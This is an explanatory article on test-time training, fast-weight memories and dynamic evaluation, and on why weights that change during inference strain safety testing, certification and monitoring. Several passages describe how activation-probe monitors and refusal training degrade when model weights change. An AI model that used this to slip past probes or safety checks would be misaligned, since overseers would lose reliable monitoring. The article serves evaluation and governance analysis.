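# Test-time training, fast weights and the assumption that deployed models are fixed

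## Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of methods in which a language model changes some of its weights while it answers a request, by training on the text it has just received. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Most language models in public use keep the same weights between releases. Safety tests, monitoring tools and regulation have developed around that practice and are not well suited to models whose weights change during use.

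### How a language model computes and how it learns

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations, that predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the lists it receives by matrices, which are grids of numbers called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. The weights exist before any request arrives, while the model computes new activations for each text. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference.

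Training is what sets the weights. The network starts from random numbers, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function then scores the prediction. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 only 0.69. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

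W ← W − η ∇L(W)

Here W is the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.480. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, which nobody has to label because it already contains the correct next token. The same is true of anything a user types or pastes into a prompt, so a prompt can also serve as training data.

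Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, three weight matrices turn each token's activations into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores the current token's query against the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and returns a mixture of the values in those proportions. The activations for a pronoun can therefore take in information from a name several pages back. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new text arrives, so serving software caches them instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, so long texts take more memory and computation to process.

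The second kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It processes each token separately, multiplying the token's activations by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by another matrix. In the classic transformer design, the MLP layer holds about two thirds of the weights in each block.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a chosen set of data, using the same gradient step as before. Because updating every weight takes a lot of memory, many developers instead train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.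 *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and notes that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models this way.

A model trained only to predict the next token has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add that tendency through refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which further updates the weights using people's ratings of sample answers. Refusals therefore depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights", which is partly why later updates can weaken refusals so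 easily.

### From training to service

The same group sums up the life of a present-day model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains the model and stops changing it, testers examine the frozen copy, and the developer then releases it. A saved copy of the weights at one moment is called a checkpoint, and in this sequence testers and users are supposed to use the same one. Praising a chatbot's answer during a conversation doesn't change its weights, as Transformer explains, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database.

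Developers release improvements as new versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra on September 3, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping one fixed snapshot per model ID and releasing any updated weights under a new ID.

Product names are less strictly tied to one set of weights than this. OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", that it periodically re-points to newer snapshots, most recently on October 7 and November 24. A customer who calls "chat-latest" in December is probably not using the same weights as in September. Outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own statements about which model a name refers to, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

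### The fixed-weight assumption

The fixed-weight assumption is that the model computes every user's answers with W₀, the checkpoint that testers examined, until the developer releases a new version. A system can violate this assumption if its weights drift over weeks of use or differ between two users at the same moment. Attaching an adapter also violates it, because the model then computes with W₀ + BA, even though the stored W₀ is unchanged.

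Four kinds of practice rest on the assumption:

- Testers run benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) on the released checkpoint, and developers take the results to describe the model that all users will meet, as Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues observe in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*.
- Providers that offer fine-tuning can screen the training data and retest the result, because weights change only when somebody deliberately starts a training run.
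- Engineers fit monitors to the activations of one checkpoint and expect the same activations to mean the same thing in service.
- Laws and government policies attach duties to a distinct version of a model, and concentrate on what happens before that version reaches users.

Administrative requirements also favor keeping deployed models fixed. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that a released model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Fine-tuning produces a different checkpoint, so these checks must be repeated. In their view, this loss of certification is a greater burden than computing time when keeping a deployed model learning.

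Researchers have measured how much monitors depend on the model checkpoint. A common monitor is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags, for example, a harmful request. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that look for requests for cyberattack help in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a probe learns where a signal lies in one particular network, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) starts from the observation that probes need retraining when the model is upgraded.

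In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision, cut the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter did so in 43% of cases, and merging the adapter into the weights instead of keeping it separate made almost no difference.

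An update can also make a probe's alarm threshold inaccurate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that a probe would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. These two studies covered ordinary updates, made before the model goes back into service, and neither tested weights that change during inference. But since a single fine-tuning run can make a probe outdated, there is little reason to be confident that probes would remain reliable in that case.

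### Fixed weights and fixed behaviour

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, though people often assume that fixed weights mean fixed behaviour. A model draws its answer y from a probability distribution p(y | c, W), where W is the weights and c is the context. The context is all of the model's input, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions. Fixing W fixes the function that maps contexts to distributions over answers, but c still changes with every message.

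Context can have a large effect on a model's stated positions and actions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on a set of questions, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked again, without any retraining. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 24.9%. The safety queries were ones that some models answered and others refused, so the positions tested included whether to refuse. When the researchers had GPT-5 act on its position instead of stating it, the shift was 40.6%. The size of the shift depends heavily on what fills the context. On a separate set of political questions, GPT-5 shifted by 13.5% after reading long texts and by only 1.7% after doing its own research.

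Changes to the software around a model can accidentally alter a commercial product's behavior without changing the model's weights. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's report *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about falling quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the causes were three changes to the product around the model, whose weights had not changed. One change lowered the default setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Another, which lasted four days, was a system-prompt instruction to be less wordy,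 and it made the code worse. Anthropic said its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

Anthropic qualifies its commitment about model IDs by telling customers that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, such as request routing and safety classifiers, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour even though the weights stay the same.

Fixed weights are useful mainly because they give testers a stable object to test. Testers can vary the context as widely as they like and know that they are exploring one function, and a failure they find will still be there later for someone to fix. They can also return to the starting state by clearing the context. If the weights change as well, testers have to ask both which contexts cause trouble and which earlier inputs could have produced weights that behave differently in the same context.

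The remedies differ too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The difference is greatest for updates that an operator keeps and builds on. An operator who has saved W₀ can always reload it, but the model then loses everything it has learned since.

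A fixed model is not automatically safe. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of reinforcement-learning systems that keep learning after release, acknowledges that developers can test fixed systems at length and catalogue their failures in advance. But it argues that the world around a fixed system keeps changing, so the system either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This argument has some force for language models, whose knowledge of software libraries, for instance, goes out of date within months. It supports updating the models somehow, but developers can do that by releasing new versions periodically, so it does not by itself favour updates in the middle of a request.

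### Kinds of update, from temporary memory to lasting change

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort adaptive systems by whether the adaptation is stored in the context, an external store, or the parameters (weights). The methods below all change weights, and are ordered from the one closest to ordinary inference to the one that leaves the most lasting changes.

1. Fast-weight memories and TTT layers: parts of the network that the model rewrites as it reads, much as an ordinary transformer fills its cache.
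2. Gradient steps on the prompt: updates to layers that the model already has, made while it works through a long text.
3. Per-request fine-tuning: a short training run on data tied to one request, before the model answers it. Most of the direct safety evidence comes from here.
4. Persistent updates: changes from any of these methods that the operator keeps for later requests, where a reset would have restored the released weights.

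## Fast-weight memories and test-time training layers

The inference-time updates closest to ordinary inference happen in memory layers designed to be updated as the model runs. These layers replace attention or work beside it. Attention keeps a growing list of keys and values, while a memory layer compresses them into a fixed number of weights, which it updates with each new piece of text. Researchers call these fast weights. The network's other weights, called slow weights, change only during training. Several large models released in 2026 contain such memory layers.

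### From fast weights to linear attention

Fast weights are older than the transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces them to proposals from the early 1980s for connections that change with a network's input. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut studied a network in which every connection was the sum of two weights that learned at different speeds. In papers from 1991 and 1992, Schmidhuber used a slow network, trained by gradient descent, to change the weights of a fast one. At each step the slow network read the input and produced two vectors, whose product became a change to the fast network's weights. The 2021 paper, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, gives his own work a central place in this history. Ba and colleagues returned to fast weights in 2016 and pointed out their relation to attention.

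Schlag and colleagues made that relation exact. Softmax is the function that converts an attention layer's scores into proportions. Without it, the layer's output y for the current query q is simply a sum over the keys and values so far, which can be regrouped:

y = Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q = W q

The outer product v kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Since all the keys and values enter only through the sum of these matrices, the layer can discard them and keep the sum:

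write: W ← W + v kᵀ
read: y = W q

This is linear attention. Apart from a normalising factor in some versions, it uses the same arithmetic as Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks, with W as the fast weights. The matrices that turn each token into a key, a value and a query are slow weights.

Fast-weight memories are appealing because they need less memory and computation than attention on long texts. If keys and values each have 128 numbers, W has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. An attention cache grows by 256 numbers per token, so it is as large as W after 64 tokens and holds 25.6 million numbers after 100,000. The total computation for a fast-weight memory grows in proportion to the text's length, while attention's grows with the square of the length.

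But a matrix of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of pairs exactly. Reading W with a stored key returns the right value only if that key is orthogonal to all the others (their dot products are zero). As Schlag and colleagues point out, a space of 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys. With more keys than that, readings mix in parts of other values.

### Overwriting and forgetting

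The additive write also has no way to revise anything. If a text first pairs a key with the value (2, 0) and later with (5, 0), the memory returns (7, 0). Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced it with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

W ← W + b(v − Wk)kᵀ

The layer reads what the memory currently returns for k, subtracts that from the new value, and writes the difference scaled by a write strength b. The slow weights compute b, which lies between 0 and 1, for each token. If k has length 1, reading it after the write returns (1 − b) times the old value plus b times the new one.

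In a small example, the memory matrix W starts at zero and stores v₁ = (2, 0) under k₁ = (1, 0), which makes its rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). It then stores v₂ = (0, 1) under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap.

| Rule for the second write | Rows of W afterwards | Reading k₁, stored as (2, 0) | Reading k₂, stored as (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.6) | (1.2, 1) |
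| Delta rule, b = 1 | (1.28, −0.96) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1.28, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, b = 0.5 | (1.64, −0.48) and (0.3, 0.4) | (1.64, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.5) |

With additive writes, k₂ returns (1.2, 1) instead of (0, 1), because 0.6 of v₁ leaks into the reading. The delta rule with b = 1 corrects k₂'s reading to exactly (0, 1), but k₁ now returns (1.28, 0.6) instead of (2, 0). The memory had returned (1.2, 0) for k₂ before the write, so the correction was (−1.2, 1), and 0.6 of that correction was also added to k₁'s reading. In general, a write changes the reading for every other stored key in proportion to that key's overlap with the new one. A model can limit this interference by learning to give unrelated things nearly orthogonal keys, but it can't avoid it once the memory is full.

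The delta rule changes one association at a time, which is slow when a text moves on to a new subject and most of the memory is out of date. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay gate, a number a between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entire memory before each write:

W ← aW + b(v − aWk)kᵀ

This layer is called Gated DeltaNet. It behaves like the plain delta rule when a is close to 1 and wipes the memory when a is close to 0. Like b, a depends on the current token. In the example, a = 0.5 and b = 1 would again store k₂ exactly, while k₁ would fade to (0.64, 0.6).

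Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and gave them needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model must recall an item hidden in a long stretch of filler. They compared Gated DeltaNet with DeltaNet, which has no decay, and Mamba2, which has decay but writes additively. With repetitive filler and 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet recalled 98.8% of the items, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba2 30.4%, so decay reduces recall when there is little to forget. When the filler was real essays and the item was a long identifier, Gated DeltaNet recalled the most at 4,000 tokens, but only 27.6%, against 22.4% for DeltaNet and 4.6% for Mamba2.

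Ordinary attention is still better at retrieval. On tasks that require finding information in real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, compared with 37.0% for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid that alternated Gated DeltaNet with attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens reached 39.0%. Later commercial designs have also combined the two.

### The delta rule as a gradient step

The delta rule looks like a bookkeeping device, but it is also a step of training. Take as the loss half the squared error between what the memory returns for k and the value it should return:

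L(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is (Wk − v)kᵀ. A gradient step with learning rate b therefore gives

W − b(Wk − v)kᵀ = W + b(v − Wk)kᵀ

which is the delta rule. The write strength is a learning rate, and Yang and colleagues note that the decay gate corresponds to weight decay, a common technique in ordinary training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Even the additive write fits the pattern. It is a gradient step with learning rate 1 on the loss −v · Wk, which rewards the memory for pointing in the direction of v but never registers that it has gone far enough.

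In the worked example, a delta-rule step with b = 1 reduces the loss on the second pair from 1.22 to zero but raises the loss on the first pair from zero to about 0.44. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem on a far larger scale, when training on new examples damages what a model learned from older ones.

### The TTT layer

If writing to memory is a gradient step, the memory does not have to be a matrix. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, let it be any small model f with weights W, trained on the text as the text comes in. They named the result a test-time training layer, or TTT layer. For a token with activations x, three learned matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q produce a key, a value and a query. The layer has a loss, an update rule and an output rule:

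ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²
W ← W − η∇ℓ(W; x)
z = f(θ_Q x; W)

At each token, the layer measures how badly f predicts the value from the key, moves W one step to reduce that error, and applies the updated f to the query to get its output z. Training a memory to return a value when given its key is called key-value binding. The target comes from the token itself, and the loss does not include the next word, although the layer exists to help predict it.

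Sun and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, in which the layer updates W while reading one text, from an outer loop, the ordinary training in which the developer trains the rest of the network on next-token prediction. The outer loop sets θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, and so determines what the memory will store and under which keys. It also sets the initial memory W₀ and a rule that gives each token its own learning rate. This requires computing how changes to the inner updates would affect the final prediction, which means taking gradients of gradients. After release, only the inner loop runs, so every text starts from the same W₀ and produces its own sequence of weights.

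Sun and colleagues built two versions. In TTT-Linear, f multiplies its input by a square matrix. In TTT-MLP, f is a two-layer network like the MLP layers of a transformer, with a middle layer four times as wide as the input. Both versions normalise the result and add the input back to it, for stability. TTT-Linear without these additions is the delta rule with b = 2η if it is updated after every token. The factor of 2 appears because the loss has no ½.

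They also proved that the layer is equivalent to linear attention when f is a plain matrix, W₀ is zero, η is ½, and the layer computes all its gradients at W₀ instead of at the latest weights. Each gradient is then −2v kᵀ, so each step adds v kᵀ to the weights, which is the same update linear attention makes. It is therefore open to argument whether such a layer is learning or merely doing a kind of attention, as a later section discusses.

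Computing each gradient at the latest weights works better but is slow, because tokens must be processed one at a time. Sun and colleagues compromised by processing tokens in groups of 16 and computing each group's gradients at the weights left by the previous group. In a model of 125 million parameters, this change alone cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. The simple linear attention they started from scored 15.23, and the finished TTT-Linear scored 11.09.

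Sun and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with transformers and with Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba2. With equal computation and 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear performed about as well as both. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions beat Mamba. In tests on books with 32,000 tokens of context, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the TTT models kept improving, as a transformer's do. TTT-MLP made better use of long contexts than TTT-Linear but spent a lot of time moving data in and out of the chip's memory. Sun and colleagues left open whether the more elaborate memories would be useful enough to justify their running time.

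### Bigger chunks and bigger memories

A graphics processor (GPU) has to load the fast weights for every update, and loading takes as long for 16 tokens as for 2,000. When each update covers only a small group of tokens, the GPU does little arithmetic per load and most of the chip sits idle. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) put typical utilization below 5% of the hardware's peak. They raised utilization to as much as 70% by updating the memory once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens.

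Updating the memory less often leaves time for a better update. Zhang and colleagues used an MLP memory, rescaled its weights after every step to stop them growing, and replaced the plain gradient step with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the gradient's strength across directions. In their largest configuration, the fast weights made up 40% of the model, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier work. Large chunks make token order harder to handle, because the update does not depend on the order of tokens within a chunk, and earlier tokens must not receive information from later ones. The language models therefore read from the memory for each chunk before updating it with that chunk, and use a sliding window of ordinary attention to cover the most recent tokens.

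The language models had 760 million and 3 billion parameters and handled 32,768 tokens. They predicted the later parts of long texts better than DeltaNet and another linear-attention model, and retrieved hidden items more accurately, even though Zhang and colleagues had given both of those models the same sliding window. The advantage appeared only with the larger MLP memory and Muon. With a plain matrix memory of equal size, updating once per chunk did worse on language than updating at every token, so the chunks themselves don't explain the advantage. The method is a more natural fit for images and video, because a frame makes an obvious chunk, and Zhang and colleagues also applied it to a video model with 14 billion parameters.

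At Google, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, concentrated on what the memory should keep. Their memory M is also a small MLP trained by key-value binding, with two additions to the gradient step:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M; x)
M ← (1 − α)M + S

They call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts a value badly. S is a running total of past gradients, known as momentum in ordinary training. It keeps the memory changing for a while after a surprising token, so the memory also records the unsurprising tokens that follow, which may be just as important. The forgetting rate α works like the decay gate in Gated DeltaNet. The slow weights compute η, θ and α from each token.

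The memory can be combined with attention in three ways. It can supply extra context to attention, run in parallel with attention and have the two outputs combined by a gate, or come before attention as a separate layer. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with up to 760 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the gated version had a perplexity of 18.61 on Wikipedia text, against 25.21 for a transformer and 19.88 for the best earlier hybrid. In a test of recalling a number from 16,000 tokens, the version that supplies extra context scored 97.4%, the memory without attention 80.2%, and Sun and colleagues' TTT layer 4.4%. Comparing the TTT layer with the memory alone is fairer, because neither used attention.

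Removing components one at a time showed that forgetting mattered most for prediction. Without it, perplexity rose from 27.01 to 29.04, while replacing the MLP memory with a matrix raised it to 28.49. These are small models, though, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original was hard to reproduce because its code was unpublished and several design choices were under-specified.

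Some of the same researchers then proposed blurring the line between fast and slow weights. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update frequency. In their view, a transformer has only the two extremes, because attention takes in every new token while the MLP layers never change after training. They compare the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

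Their alternative, the continuum memory system, replaces a transformer's MLP block with several that update at different rates. The quick ones adapt to the current text but soon forget it, while the slow ones hold knowledge for longer, so the model can partly recover from a slower block what a quick one has lost. Their test model, Hope, combines this system with a version of the Titans memory that also learns its own update rule. They tested it on learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and finding facts in long texts, and describe the results as promising and the designs as proofs of concept. Behrouz and colleagues go further than the others by arguing for models that have no separate training and test phases and manage their knowledge continually, which matters for safety testing.

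All these designs require training a new network. *MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small MLP memory beside every layer of an existing transformer, whose own weights stay frozen. It reads a document in segments of 512 tokens and takes a gradient step on each memory after every segment. Each memory's loss depends only on activations in its own layer, so the gradient doesn't pass through the rest of the network and the step takes little compute. When a question arrives, MoNe stops updating the memories. They turn the question's tokens into extra keys and values, which the frozen attention layers use to answer without rereading the document.

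Cho and colleagues at Qualcomm tested MoNe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough for a phone. MoNe increased the model's parameter count by 6.4%. At 128,000 tokens, MoNe found 96% of single hidden items, compared with 28% for the plain model given the whole document and 89% for a search system that fetched relevant passages. When the document contained many similar keys, MoNe found 94%, the plain model 0% and the search system 71%. Peak memory use fell from 7.07 to 1.41 gigabytes, and computation fell by about 81%.

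The plain model collapsed partly because it was built for 32,000 tokens. MoNe did better even within that range, but it had adapters trained to use its memory, and the tests were synthetic. With any fast-weight design, including MoNe, an operator must choose whether to discard the finished memory after one question or keep it, use it for further questions and extend it as new text arrives.

### Fast-weight layers in released models

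The MLP memories described above are research prototypes, built into language models of at most 3 billion parameters. Matrix memories that follow the gated delta rule, by contrast, are part of large models from two Chinese developers, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, and anyone can download the weights.

The Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The Qwen team kept that ratio in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the team's technical report, gives the gated delta rule as the layers' update and describes linear attention as "a fast-weight memory".

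The same report explains the choice by comparing three test models, each with 25 billion parameters and trained on 480 billion tokens. The version with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.81% over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.87% for the version with full attention in every layer and 51.15% for a third that used short attention windows in place of Gated DeltaNet. The Gated DeltaNet version beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test. The Qwen team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component produced each gain. The team keeps one attention layer in four because a fixed-size memory can't retrieve individual tokens as exactly as attention can.

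Moonshot AI uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, which appeared in its Kimi Linear model in 2025. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole memory by one factor, whereas Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each dimension of the keys, so it can preserve some features while others fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update, which in the notation used above is

W ← WD + b(v − WDk)kᵀ

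where D is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. If all the factors are equal, this is Gated DeltaNet again.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model of 2.8 trillion parameters built on this layer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI released the weights on July 27 and that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, followed on November 4 with the same 69 layers and a new kind of attention in the other 24. At release, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough detail about their main commercial models for outsiders to tell whether those models contain such layers.

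These layers contribute substantially to what the model computes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training Qwen3.5, reports that removing the linear layers multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The first figure is weak evidence of what the linear layers contribute, because removing most of a trained network's layers would ruin almost any model. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) is more informative. It finds that in hybrid models the attention layers look up earlier text, but the linear layers help construct the query used for the lookup. The fast weights therefore store a compressed version of the text and can also influence which earlier passage the model draws on.

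When a model is deployed, its fast weights behave much like a cache. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, describes K3's memory as a fixed-size state that each new token overwrites in place. The downloaded checkpoint does not change. Two people using K3 at the same time share all its slow weights, but their requests use different fast-weight matrices because their texts differ.

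Strictly speaking, this already breaks the assumption that every user meets the same weights, but the practical effect is small. The released checkpoint includes the rule for updating the matrices, so anyone who tests K3 on a prompt also tests the fast weights that the prompt produces. Resetting the memory to its original state before a new text removes every trace of the old one. Testers face the usual problem of covering enough different inputs, including very long ones, which strain a fixed-size memory most. Testing becomes harder when a model also rewrites the MLP layers that hold what it learned in training.

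## Updating a model's own layers as it reads

A language model can also adapt to a text by training layers it already has, using the same next-token loss as in its original training. The idea dates from 2010, when Mikolov and colleagues proposed what is now called dynamic evaluation. For years researchers used it to improve scores on prediction benchmarks. Since late 2025 several groups have developed it into a method for handling long prompts, and some versions work on existing models.

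### Dynamic evaluation

The first detailed study came from Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*. They cut a text into short segments, five words long in their word-level tests. The model predicts a segment with its current weights, and a gradient step on that segment then updates the weights for the next one. Scoring comes before updating, so the model gets no credit for text it has already trained on. If s is the segment just read and W₀ the weights as training left them, the update is

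W ← W − η∇L(s; W) + λ(W₀ − W)

The last term pulls the weights back towards W₀. If λ is 0.01, each step undoes 1% of the accumulated change, so the influence of older text fades.

The method works because texts are repetitive. For example, a name that appears once in an article will probably appear again. On Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, dynamic evaluation cut the perplexity of the strongest model tested from 57.7 to 51.1. On WikiText-2, which keeps Wikipedia articles in their original order, perplexity fell from 66.1 to 44.3. Both results came from small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extended the method to Transformer-XL, a transformer that reads text in segments.

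Clark, Guu and colleagues (2022) report in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* that dynamic evaluation takes more than three times the computation of ordinary inference. An operator who processes many texts at once also needs a separate copy of the changed weights for each text. Krause and colleagues reduced the memory this requires by training a small added matrix and leaving the original weights unchanged, much as LoRA adapters do now.

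Another of its flaws is that ordinary training optimizes the starting weights, W₀, to predict well without further updates, and nothing ensures that a gradient step on one passage will help with the next. Clark and colleagues addressed this by adding a layer of fast weights to a transformer and applying the updates during training as well, so that the model learned to use them well.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, showed how much it can help to train a model's starting weights for updating as it reads. They removed the attention layers from a small transformer, which left it with no memory of anything before the current token, and let it update its MLP layers while reading 128 tokens. The updates barely improved its predictions when it started from ordinary weights, but it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention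 when its starting weights had been trained for these updates.

### End-to-end test-time training

The full method, TTT-E2E, uses a transformer whose attention covers only the most recent 8K tokens (K here means 1,024). Any information from further back has to survive in the weights. The model reads a prompt in three repeating steps:

1. It predicts every token in a batch of 1K tokens, using its attention window and its current weights.
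2. It averages the next-token losses ℓₜ over the batch and takes one gradient step, W ← W − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(W), where b is the batch size.
3. It moves on to the next batch with the new weights.

A 128K prompt contains 128 batches, so the model updates its weights 128 times before it starts to answer. The attention window must be at least as long as a batch to cover text that is not yet in the weights. In tests, larger batches made predictions worse, while smaller ones made training unstable and left much of the hardware idle.

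Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change. When Tandon and colleagues also updated the attention, embedding and normalisation layers, training became unstable. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three MLPs provided too little storage for long contexts, and updating twelve did about as well as updating six. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed during inference, to protect knowledge from pretraining. The researchers made all the MLPs narrower to keep the total number of weights the same. A later section considers whether the fixed MLPs could also protect refusals.

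The outer loop prepares the starting weights by treating each training text as if it were a prompt. It runs the updates on the text and averages the losses along the way:

𝓛(W₀) = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, i counts the batches and t runs over the tokens in batch i. Ordinary training would have ℓₜ(W₀) in every term. In TTT-E2E, the loss on a later batch depends on W₀ through all the earlier updates, so the outer loop favours starting weights that improve when updated. As with TTT layers, this requires gradients of gradients.

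TTT layers train each memory separately, by key-value binding. TTT-E2E uses a single inner loss, the error in the model's final prediction, which is why its inventors call it end-to-end. They compared the two methods in models with 760 million parameters. The loss was 2.827 with no updates, 2.818 with key-value binding and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. Replacing the inner loss accounted for nearly all of the improvement from 2.818 to 2.805.

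### What the updates preserve, and what they cost

The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E predicted text from books slightly better than full attention did, and the margin stayed about the same from 8K to 128K tokens of context. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet did worse relative to full attention as the context grew. TTT-E2E processed a 128K prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention.

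Some of this advantage has little to do with storing the text, because TTT-E2E already predicted better than full attention within the first 1K tokens, before any update had happened. Tandon and colleagues suggest, as an untested intuition, that a fixed model has to be ready for everything that might come later, while starting weights that will soon change need to suit only the text at hand. Whatever the reason, the early advantage means that a model trained with the outer loop behaves differently from an ordinarily trained one, even on prompts too short to trigger an update.

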